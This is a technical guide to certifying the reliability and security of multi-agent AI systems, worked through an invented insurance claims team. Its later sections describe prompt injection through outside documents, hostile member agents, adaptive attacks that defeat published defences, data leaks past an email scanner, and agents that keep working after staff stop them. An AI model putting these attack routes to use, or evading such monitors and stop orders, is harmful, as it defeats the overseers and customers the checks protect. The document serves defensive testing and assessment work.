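Ignoring the correlation between runs can produce a false certificate. Gan and colleagues wanted to certify that an automatic judge of agents' work would keep its errors within a set limit. According to a method that assumed independent runs, the chance of exceeding the limit on one collection should have been at most 5%, but when they redrew the sample of tasks many times, the errors exceeded it in 17.5% of the samples. Their own method uses such redrawn samples, but it can't help when the test record has no failures, because the redrawn samples then have none either.

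The cheapest remedy is to use more claims and fewer repeats. If the invented insurer can pay for 300 runs, running 300 different claims drawn at random from last year's files will support a 1% limit, while running thirty claims ten times each will not. The claims must differ in substance, because fifty versions of one burst-pipe claim with new names and amounts are probably closer to repeats than to new claims. Measuring consistency and pass^k still requires repeats, so the assessor should plan a separate, smaller set of claims for them.

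### Spread, containment and recovery time

A team's success rate can't be calculated from its agents' individual success rates alone. If each of the four invented agents worked correctly on 99% of claims and their errors were independent, all four would work correctly on 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of claims. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents on the same model tended to fail together, which makes this multiplication invalid. Assuming independence can be dangerous when one agent checks another. If the assessment agent and the orchestrator each miss 5% of inflated invoices, only 0.25% get through when their errors are independent, but 5% get through when both miss the same ones.

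The assessor also needs measures of the whole team. Spread is how far an error travels from where it started. Containment is the share of errors that the system stops before they do the harm named in the clause. Recovery time runs from the start of the error until its effects have been repaired and the repair has been checked.

To measure all three, the tester can put 100 wrong figures into the invented team's claim files, one per claim, and follow them through the traces. The results might look like this:

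| Stage | Claims affected |
|---|---|
| The records agent passes on the wrong figure | 100 |
| The assessment agent uses it to calculate a payment | 80 |
| The correspondence agent tells the customer the wrong amount | 12 |
| The wrong payment goes out | 1 |

Containment is 99%, because only one wrong payment left the insurer. The table also shows that the agents caught few of the errors and the payment service stopped most of them. An end-to-end score would not show this dependence on a single control. The clause requires 95% confidence, so the tester would still need 473 runs in total with no more than this one failure.

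Yang and colleagues note that stopping an error from spreading doesn't undo its earlier effects, and that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment. In this invented example, 12 customers still have an email with the wrong amount, and most of the claim files still contain the wrong figure. Recovery time should run until the insurer has corrected both.

Average recovery time is misleading if it leaves out runs that never recover. If nine runs recover in two minutes each and a tenth never does, the average would still be reported as two minutes. It is better to report the share of runs that recover within a time limit, such as 90% within 15 minutes.

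Each measure needs a stated unit. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 calculated an "attack success rate", but the term covered different events in different studies. A 60% rate per message is not comparable to a 60% rate per run. The traces also have to show which event caused which. Twenty of the evaluations used full traces, but only one of those 20 mapped how the recorded events depended on one another. Without such a map, a tester may know that two agents had the same wrong figure but not whether one got it from the other.

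### Removing the link between agents

The tester runs the same claims with and without the link between the agents to tell whether a failure comes from their interaction or from one agent alone. The insurer needs to know because the fix might be a better model for the agent or a better form for the handoff.

Cutting the link would stop the work, so the tester replaces it with something known to be correct. For the link between the records agent and the assessment agent, a test program could take the policy details straight from the database and send them in the usual form.

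Suppose the invented team makes 24 wrong payments in 400 claims with the normal link and 8 in the same 400 claims with the replacement. The failure rate falls from 6% to 2%, so about four percentage points come from the interaction and the other two would have occurred without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates is roughly one to seven points.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure, and the same distinctions work for ordinary errors.

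| Role of the interaction | What the comparison shows | Example from the invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is about as common without the link | The assessment agent misreads blurred invoices |
| Amplified | The failure becomes rarer or less serious, but remains | A confident summary from the records agent makes the assessment agent less careful |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | Customer records leak through the records agent and the correspondence agent together |
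| Structurally multi-agent | Removing the link also removes the property under test | The orchestrator's second opinion copies the assessment agent's |

For a structurally multi-agent failure, the tester has to keep both agents and change something about their relationship. In half of the runs of the last example, the tester could have the orchestrator work out its own amount before it sees the assessment agent's answer. If the orchestrator agrees with wrong amounts much less often in those runs, its second opinion in the other runs was not independent.

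Few studies make the comparison needed to tell whether having several agents caused a failure. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of failures that a single agent could also have had, and only six of these evaluations ran a single agent for comparison. In another group of 36, which overlaps with the first, a single-agent version made no sense, and only 12 varied the relationship between the agents. The rest may show that a multi-agent system failed, but not that it failed because it had several agents. Interaction can also make a system safer, for example when one agent catches another's mistakes, so the comparison may favour keeping the agents connected.

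These comparisons need more runs than establishing a limit on the failure rate does. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per system. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) finds that identifying the best way for an agent to recover can take hundreds or thousands of runs per option when success rates differ by only five to ten percentage points. Using the same claims on both sides of a comparison reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. An assessor will probably still have to limit the comparison to a few links, starting with those that lead to payments or outgoing email.

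### Keeping severe failures out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score from consistency, predictability and robustness, but leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have an excellent average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

Even a score for safety alone can hide the worst cases. The study multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the mean severity of those violations, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one team commits 40 minor violations in 1,000 claims, such as sending letters without a reference number, each with a severity of 0.25. It scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A second team commits only ten violations in 1,000 claims, but each time it emails medical details to a stranger, which has a severity of 1. It also scores 1 − 0.01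 × 1 = 0.99, though any insurer and its customers would prefer the first team.

A certificate should therefore report the number of severe failures, the number of runs, and the upper limit on the severe failure rate that these support. Severe failures should also have their own pass mark. One confirmed leak of medical details should stop certification until the insurer has found and fixed the cause, however good the other scores are. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to grade severity. In a certification test, people would need to check such grades, because a single misgraded leak could change the outcome.

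Even thousands of test runs without a severe failure can leave a large risk. After 2,995 such runs, the assessor can put the rate of severe failures below 0.1%, but at 400 claims a day that limit would still allow two severe failures every five days. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the assessor would need almost 30,000 runs without a severe failure. For severe failures, test results can only supplement a control that blocks the harmful action, such as the program that scans the invented team's outgoing email.

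## Testing how the system handles faults

Once the assessor has chosen the measures and the number of runs, testing can begin with accidental faults. In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes an error, such as a lost message or a failed tool, to see how the system responds. Engineers have long done this to hardware and cloud services because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in live use. Deliberate attacks by outsiders need separate tests.

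### Listing the boundaries and choosing the faults

The assessor starts from the scope statement and lists every boundary that information crosses: each handoff, tool, shared record and outside service, and each point where a person has to answer. The invented claims team has 14 boundaries, of which eight are one-way links between agents. The other six are the claim file, the customer database, the payment service, the email service, the supplier's model and the queue of payments waiting for a handler's approval.

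For each boundary, the assessor chooses faults that could plausibly occur there. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, drew up a list for messages from 31 technical standards and earlier studies. They sort faults by what the receiving agent observes, such as a message that is late, missing, incomplete, altered, repeated, out of date or in the wrong format. *ReliabilityBench* has a similar list for tools, which includes refusing requests because there have been too many and returning data in a changed format. Applied to the invented team, the two lists suggest faults like these:

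| Boundary | Faults to inject |
|---|---|
| Handoff from the records agent to the assessment agent | The message comes late, comes twice or lacks a field |
| Claim file | An agent reads an old version, or two agents write to it at once |
| Customer database | It refuses requests for a minute, or returns dates in a new format |
| Payment service | It reports success but sends no money, or it sends the money and the confirmation disappears |
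| Supplier's model | The answer stops halfway or never comes |
| Approval queue | A handler approves a payment after the amount has changed |

Testers should specify faults as the agents would see them, because a fault deeper in the network may never reach an agent. Zhou and colleagues caused network faults in 3,600 runs, and 36% of the runs showed none of the symptoms the study tracked. Corrupted packets mostly had no visible effect. The receiving agent saw a fixed delay as a late message in 58% of runs and as a timeout in the rest.

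*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can run some of these tests by injecting faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It records matching traces for the baseline and faulted runs, but users have to compare them by hand. The tool doesn't yet cover faults in memory or coordination, so an assessor of the invented team would have to write separate code to test the claim file.

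### Running the tests in order

The tester starts with baseline runs, which use the same claims and software as the fault runs, with the fault injector switched on but passing everything through unchanged. If the baseline left out the injector, any slowdown or error the injector itself caused would look like an effect of the fault.

The tester then injects one fault per run, so that a difference from the baseline has one likely cause. After each run, a program compares what the sender sent with what the receiver got, to check that the fault took effect. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulted runs in their main experiment, but 318 ended before the fault was due. They left these runs out of the analysis. Counting such runs as passes would overstate how well the system handles faults.

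For each run, the tester records what the receiving agent saw, what changed afterwards in the other agents' work, and how the task ended. From these records, the tester can tell whether the system contained the fault, amplified it or recovered from it. The final result alone isn't enough, because in the same study 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had visibly affected the agents' work. Working out from the trace which step caused a failure is a separate job.

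Combinations of faults come last because there are so many of them. The invented team has 14 boundaries with five faults at each, which makes 70 single faults. The smallest test that can support a 95% success rate takes 59 runs, so testing all 70 one at a time takes 4,130 runs. The 70 faults form 2,415 pairs, which would take more than 142,000 runs to test.

The most useful pairs of faults to test are probably those in which the second fault disables the system's defence against the first. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a chain of agents that could detect corrupted evidence and ask for it again. The chain recovered in all 18 runs when they corrupted only the original message, but in none when the same corruption also affected the replacement.

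### Lost and damaged messages

The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested systems of several agents, and it is the most direct evidence on faults in handoffs. They built three workflows in AutoGen, a framework for connecting agents:

- a chain, in which a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence and a final agent decides
- a supervisor, which delegates the task to a worker and then checks the evidence and decides
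- a chain with a bypass, which also sends the worker's evidence straight to the final agent

The bypass version is called "Flat", although it involves no discussion among equals. Each workflow was run on 100 tasks, three times per task, with each of three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work.

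The bypass version succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor. Some of these tasks would have failed even without a fault. Of the tasks that each system had completed when no fault occurred, the chain and the supervisor failed about 97% once a fault occurred, while the bypass version failed between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for a well-built product. The workflows had no special protection against the faults, and for some tasks a correct answer was counted as a failure if it came without the expected evidence. The comparison between workflows is more useful than the rates.

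The bypass helped only when the fault occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. When the worker's message to the next agent disappeared, the bypass raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When an earlier message disappeared, the bypass changed the rate by less than one point, because both routes depended on the same missing information. Switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the bypass rescued 19% to 27%. An insurer whose team fails such a test should therefore look for a second route for the information before paying for a better model.

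A system can also recover from losing information if it receives the same information again. In the website administration tasks, the testers deleted a tool's result while the agent was still browsing. In 82 of 110 such runs with DeepSeek, the agent later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs, in which the agent received no further table, all failed.

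Damaged messages were harder to notice than lost ones. Zhou and colleagues call a failure "silent" when the system carries on without immediate warning and then fails. Among failures with complete detection records, 76% of those caused by incomplete messages were silent, compared with none of those caused by the loss of the worker's evidence. A test that only deletes messages would therefore overstate how well a system detects faults. For the invented insurer, a repair invoice that arrives without its second page is probably more dangerous than one that doesn't arrive.

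The two kinds of fault also need different defences. In a separate experiment with 106 failed runs, resending messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 68%. Checking the content and fetching it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent rescued the other 32%. Neither defence rescued any run that the other did, so an assessor who tests only one leaves one kind of fault untested.

Published failure rates don't transfer well between tasks. Even with the bypass, altering the content of a message caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software-repair runs. The hypothetical insurer can't use either number to predict how an altered message would affect a water-damage claim.

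### Agents that give wrong or inconsistent answers

Sometimes a message arrives intact but the agent that sent it is wrong. Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may send wrong answers, or different answers to different recipients, while the others cannot tell that it is faulty. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors. In the classical setting, a group is guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty.

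Language models seemed to do much better in Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They connected seven agents in networks of six shapes, with up to six of the agents faulty. With six faulty agents, the groups still answered seven to nine of ten maths questions correctly. On ten questions about safe behaviour, they got one to nine right, depending on the shape of the network and where the faulty agents were placed.

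However, the faulty agents in this test were mostly weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, that were still trying to answer. In a chain of seven agents, 63% of the first answers to the maths questions were right. The one good agent could account for at most 14 of those percentage points, so the "faulty" agents must have been right more than half the time. Real faults can be much worse. The researchers had also hand-picked the ten questions in each set to separate strong models from weak ones.

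Zheng and colleagues proposed giving more weight to agents that are more confident. In one version of their method, the agents report their own confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this with faulty agents that always claim to be 100% confident. They put three of these agents in a group with four good agents, which ran on GPT-5.6-Sol and had solved every problem in a competition maths set. After the discussion, the good agents' accuracy had fallen to 10%.

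Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and revises its answer based on the rest. With this method, the good agents kept 93% accuracy. It requires many model calls, since seven agents that hold six rounds of discussion make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question. The tests used groups of seven or nine agents without tools, one type of dishonest behaviour, and questions with a single checkable answer.

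The invented claims team couldn't use either method, because both need several agents to answer the same question. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that adding agents doesn't add redundancy when they work on different subtasks. If the records agent reports the wrong amount for the customer's share of the cost, no other agent has its own figure to compare it with. An assessor can still borrow the idea of false confidence when injecting a wrong figure, which should arrive in a firm, plausible message because a doubtful one is too easy to catch.

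### Evidence from single agents

Much of the other research on faults tests one agent at a time. It can help an assessor decide which faults to inject, but it doesn't show what a second agent would do with the first agent's output.

*ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks such as booking meetings and handling returns. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the testers reworded the instructions, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through, which the benchmark classes as medium changes. The fall reflects sensitivity to wording rather than tool failures.

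The benchmark's results on tool failures are less certain. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when tools timed out and in 93.75% when they hit the tools' rate limits. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is between one failure and five, which could be due to chance. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. These results don't support the idea that more self-reflection helps, but the samples are too small to show that it makes recovery worse.

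*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in October, again as single agents. It altered one input at a time: the user's request, the written procedure, the context from earlier work or the description of a tool. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 across 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 across 25 tasks that used ordinary software tools.

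A good score on undisturbed tasks did not predict robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best undisturbed score on the professional tasks, 88.0, but lost nearly half of it when inputs changed, while GPT-5.6-Sol started at 85.5 and lost about 6%. An insurer that chose a model by ordinary benchmark scores could easily pick the more fragile one.

Xu and colleagues also read the traces of 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with an altered input although it had completed the unaltered task. In 27 of these runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect a changed input in any of the 30. The most common first mistake, in 13 traces, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. In a multi-agent system, the next agent would probably receive that value without any warning.

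### How architecture affects the spread of errors

Early work suggested that a hierarchy was the safest design. Huang and colleagues introduced mistakes into agents' responses and compared three ways of organising the agents. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance dropped by 5.5% in the hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two. Letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

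Later experiments show that this advice holds only under some conditions. The supervisor workflow that Zhou and colleagues tested is also a hierarchy, but it did as badly as a plain chain, probably because of the type of fault. A supervisor can correct a worker's mistake if it sees the work, but it cannot check a message that never arrives. A hierarchy with only one route for evidence can therefore tolerate faulty workers but still fail when a connection does, so an assessor needs to test both kinds of fault.

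Studies also disagree about whether a central agent slows the spread of errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an error spread faster through a central hub than through a decentralised network, with fitted rates of 0.67 and 0.37, although nearly every agent had the error by the end in both cases. In contrast, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that systems with an orchestrator contained errors better than those without one.

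Both results make sense if the outcome depends on how the central agent behaves. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator checked the other agents' work before combining it. A central agent that passes everything on without checking reaches every agent at once, so it spreads an error faster than any other agent could. The assessor of the invented team should therefore inject wrong information at the orchestrator as well as at the agents around it.

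Two often-quoted figures from Kim and colleagues are a 17.2-fold amplification of errors when agents work independently and a 4.4-fold amplification with an orchestrator. Both are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the traces. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. They did not inject faults in the study. A standard that limits "error amplification" would have to specify whether the limit applies to extra work or to failed tasks.

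The same study is the best source on whether adding agents helps. It compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving every design a similar computing budget. On average, adding agents changed performance by −0.3%, but the results varied widely by task.

The type of task explains much of this. In financial analysis, agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, and an orchestrated team raised the score from 0.35 to 0.63. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent scored 0.57, while the multi-agent designs scored between 0.17 and 0.35, partly because they used their budget on messages about work that one agent could do directly.

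The design also matters within a task. On web research, agents that talked to each other did 9% better than a single agent, while agents that worked in isolation did 35% worse. The language model matters too, because extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, since it comes from a statistical model that explained about 37% of the variation in performance, and the newest systems tested were GPT-5 and others from 2025. Stronger models now pass 45% on many more tasks, so adding agents purely to improve accuracy is probably harder to justify than it was.

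Having agents check each other's output can still be worth the overhead. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, at the company Isotopes AI, describe a system where critic agents can veto another agent's output. They report that the system caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%.

The invented team handles each claim in sequence, checking the policy, then setting the amount, then making the payment. Sequential work of this kind benefited least from extra agents, so the assessor could reasonably ask the insurer to run a single agent on the same claims and compare the results. If the single agent does as well, the insurer needs another reason to divide the work, such as keeping payment permissions away from the agent that writes to outsiders.

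### One lost confirmation in the claims team

Suppose the assessment agent in the invented team orders a payment and sends a confirmation to the orchestrator, but the tester deletes the confirmation. Under the lost-message clause, the team must settle the claim correctly or pass it to a handler within 15 minutes in at least 95% of runs. It must never pay the same invoice twice.

The tester draws 200 different claims from last year's files and first runs them without the fault. The team settles 182 correctly, passes 16 to a handler, pays the wrong amount on two, and pays no invoice twice.

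The tester then runs the same 200 claims with the fault. In 14 of them, the claim goes to a handler before the assessment agent has ordered any payment, so there is no confirmation to delete. The other 186 runs end as follows:

| What the team does | Runs | Response to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator asks whether the payment went out, then closes the claim correctly | 151 | Recovered |
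| The orchestrator passes the claim to a handler within 15 minutes | 27 | Contained |
| The orchestrator waits for more than 15 minutes | 3 | Neither contained nor recovered in time |
| The orchestrator repeats its request and the assessment agent pays again | 5 | Amplified |

The team fails because the clause allows no double payments. The baseline had none, so the lost message and the team's response to it are the likely cause. In these five runs, the orchestrator caused the double payments while trying to recover, by repeating an action when it could have asked a question.

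All five claims ended with the status "settled", and each customer got one email with the correct amount. A tester who checked only the status and the email would have counted three failures in 186 runs and might have passed the team, because a test of that size can have up to four failures and still support a 95% success rate. The tester has to check the payment service's own records to find the second payment.

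The insurer could fix the problem by giving each payment order a unique number and having the payment service reject repeats. The tester would then rerun the test on new claims. A sensible combination to try next is deleting the assessment agent's reply when the orchestrator asks whether the payment went out, since 151 of the runs relied on that reply.

### Tests that give false comfort

For every fault, the report should name the boundary where it could occur and give a reason to expect it there, such as a past incident. Otherwise, even a long list of faults can reveal little about the system. A tester could corrupt 10,000 network packets, see no wrong payments and report a perfect score, even though the network software had probably repaired or discarded every packet before it could affect an agent. Testing the invented team for errors in long-term memory would be equally pointless, because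 its agents keep no memory between claims.

A system can also reach the correct final result and still leave an error in its records. In one set of runs with the bypass, Zhou and colleagues found that every faulted run succeeded because the second route supplied the right answer in time, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. If this happened at the invented insurer, the customer would get the right payment, but the claim file could still contain the wrong figure, and a handler who later reopened the claim might rely on it.

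Some tests count an agent as ignoring evidence it never had. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,191 faulted runs of single agents that handled retail orders and airline bookings. In one fault, a tool reports changing a booking but leaves the record unchanged. The agent can discover this by rereading the record, but it may do so only after telling the customer that the change went through, or not at all.

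Across all the faults in their study, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and the contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs. An agent that misses such evidence needs to read more carefully, or a program has to make the comparison for it. In the other 27 runs the evidence came too late, so the agent needs a rule that makes it check before using the information. In the invented team, that rule would have the correspondence agent confirm with the payment service that the money has gone out before it emails the customer.

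## Testing how the system handles attacks

Attackers, unlike faults such as lost messages, look for another way through when a defence stops them. For example, someone who wants an inflated payment from the invented insurer can keep changing the request until one version works. A standard therefore has to specify more for attacks than for faults: where the simulated attackers start, which results count as failures, how hard the testers must try, and what an assessor may conclude if the testers find no failures.

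### Where attacks start and where they lead

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by starting position:

- Outside content: the attacker controls something the agents read or a service they use, such as a repairer's invoice.
- Authorised user: the attacker has a legitimate way in, such as a customer account or a claims handler's login.
- Member agent: the attacker controls one or more of the agents.
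- Shared infrastructure: the attacker controls a component that several agents rely on, such as the shared records or the monitoring.

What an attacker can do depends on more than their position in the system. An attacker who controls the correspondence agent for one claim is less dangerous than one who controls it for a month. A test plan should also state the attacker's powers, how long they last and what the system is supposed to protect.

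An attack from any of these positions can cause several kinds of failure. Harmful influence may spread beyond the agent that received it, or agents that should check each other independently may stop doing so. The agents may make a bad group decision, or the system may drift from its authorised goal. Private information may reach someone with no right to it, an agent may use its authority for a purpose nobody approved, and one attack may block the service for everyone else. Researchers have studied spread and group decisions much more than drift or blocked service, so a lack of published attacks that block service does not show that systems are safe from them.

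### A coverage table for the claims team

An attack crosses one or more of six interfaces between its start and its result. The assessor builds a coverage table with the interfaces as rows and the attacker positions as columns, then writes in each cell a result that must not occur. Testers can choose their own methods because the cells specify only results.

| Interface | Outside content | Authorised user | Member agent | Shared infrastructure |
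|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission: what enters the system | A false invoice counts as verified | A customer opens another customer's claim | An agent admits a new agent | An unlisted agent joins |
| Message transfer: what agents send each other | A repairer's statement loses its source | A customer's statement arrives as a handler's decision | One agent passes for another | A message changes on the way |
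| Shared state: what agents store and reread | A rejected figure stays in the claim file | One claim affects another | An agent alters another agent's entry | The claim file changes without a log entry |
| Authority and action: who uses which permission | Money goes to the wrong account | A payment above $2,000 goes out without approval | The assessment agent pays on the correspondence agent's word | The payment service accepts a false approval |
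| Joint decision: how agents settle on a result | Two agents accept the same inflated invoice | An objection raises a correct amount | A disagreement never reaches a handler | The recorded decision differs from the real one |
| Detection and intervention: what stops a bad run | Another customer's data passes the email scanner | A handler approves their own claim | An agent keeps working after staff stop it | The log or the scanner stops without an alert |

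The assessor then records how each cell of the table was tested, or why it wasn't. The invented insurer's scope statement excludes handlers' phone calls and the supplier's training of the model, so the table should list attacks through either route as untested.

Testers can't give all 24 cells equal time. Any stranger can send the team a document, but an attacker would have to break in to tamper with its log. So the outside-content column probably deserves the most effort, especially where that content can lead to payments or outgoing email.

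A system could pass the tests in every cell and still be vulnerable to an attack that crosses several cells, such as hostile text that honest agents relay to an agent with a privileged tool. The testing should therefore also cover complete routes, such as the one from an uploaded invoice to a payment.

### Five questions about every defence

Yang and colleagues describe each defence by five properties: the path it targets, what it observes, how it intervenes, what must be trustworthy for it to work, and how the system recovers if the defence fails. An assessor can use these properties as a checklist. Here is the checklist for the program that scans the invented team's outgoing email for other customers' data.

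| Property | What the assessor asks | Answer for the email scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Which failure does it prevent, and by which route? | Leaks by email, but not through the reference text on a payment |
| Observation | How much of the run can it see? | Each finished email, but not the messages between agents that led to it |
| Intervention | What can it change, and is that early enough? | It can hold an email before it leaves |
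| Trust boundary | What must be trustworthy for it to work? | The customer database, and the rule that all email goes through the scanner |
| Recovery | What can staff repair if it fails? | They can't recall the email, so they must warn the customer and look for other leaks |

The payment reference is a second way for data to leave the company. Blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect the customer if another route stays open, so testers should look for other routes while the scanner is running. They should also test recovery, for example by staging a leak of made-up customer data and checking whether staff find every copy.

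An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, leaves out attacks that failed only because the agent could not do the task. It then measures the stage at which the defence worked in the remaining cases. If the insurer's correspondence agent fails to leak a record only because it can't open the attachment, no defence has prevented the leak, and a more capable model might open the attachment and leak the record.

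### What 44 evaluations measure and omit

Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations, of which 42 test an attack or failure. Only 16 of those 42 also test a defence. The other two of the 44 study privacy without an explicit attacker.

Most of the works, 34 of the 44 by the review's classification, assume that an agent inside the system has turned hostile. Fifteen include a hostile user, ten include hostile outside content, and ten include compromised infrastructure (some works include more than one of these threats). An assessor who used an existing benchmark could easily spend most of the budget on hostile member agents, although the invented team's most obvious exposure is to documents from strangers.

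Membership is also fixed in 42 of the works, and the other two allow only limited creation of agents under one administrator. This suits the invented team, whose membership is closed, but it leaves out how agents join, gain trust and lose access. Ten works use deception games or negotiations, and many others use artificial tasks with predefined roles. Only 32 works give information about the model and only 18 give the exact number of agents, so an assessor would struggle to repeat many of the tests. Few include the comparison needed to show that interaction between agents caused a failure.

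Benchmark scores are hard to compare because "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. According to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), success may mean that a model produced forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed an outside system. Newer benchmarks still define success differently. In *MADBench* (2026), which tests debates between agents, an attack succeeds if the group's final answer is wrong. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), it succeeds if the agent violates the task's security conditions.

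*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* proposes reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's response, whether it changed what the agent decided or did, and whether it caused verifiable harm. At the invented insurer, the assessment agent might accept a false instruction in 30% of attempts and order a payment in 10%. If the payment service blocked all of those payments, the rate of verifiable harm would be 0%.

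*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that try to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But its own method could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got one. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 succeeded.

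The program that judges whether attacks succeed can also distort a comparison between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other. A standard should require people to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system.

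### Why a low attack success rate is weak evidence

The earlier calculation, in which 299 clean runs support a 1% limit on the failure rate, assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the team will handle, and that the fault behaves the same way after certification. Neither assumption holds for attacks. Test attacks come from particular people with limited time and ideas, and later attackers will look for whatever those people missed. At best, 299 failed attacks support a 1% limit on how often further attempts of the same kind would succeed.

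Attacks adapted to a defence or model can succeed far more often than existing ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported the same pattern for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the best new attack tailored to the model succeeded in 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the rise did not come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

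A low average can also hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models running as single agents. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% of the time, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

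Attackers can often try again easily. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate on five tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which ten tries brought the rate close to 100% for most models on a selected set of attacks. The assessor should therefore report the chance of success within the number of tries a real attacker could make. The invented insurer could reduce the number of tries by sending a claim to a handler after two suspicious uploads.

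Test rates can also exaggerate the danger. Participants in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But the official rates also leave out some harmful actions, because an attack generally counted only if the agent's final response concealed it. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, roughly twice its official rate. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly.

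A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. One confirmed payment to the wrong account proves that the invented team has that weakness, however many other attempts failed. A standard should therefore treat attack testing mainly as a search for failures. The rule that one confirmed severe failure stops certification should apply here too.

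### What makes the evidence stronger

"No attack succeeded" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. The report should give the number of testers, their hours, attempts and tools, and what they could see of the system. It should also give the date of each successful attack. If testers were still finding new failures on the last day, they probably stopped too early. In the competition, the number of successful attacks against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

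Testers should know the defences so that they can adapt their attacks to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called an evaluation "fundamentally flawed" if it made no attempt to do this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that tests without such adaptation are a useful baseline but can overestimate security. The fictional insurer should give testers the confidential annex to its scope statement, including the list of permissions and the email scanner's rules.

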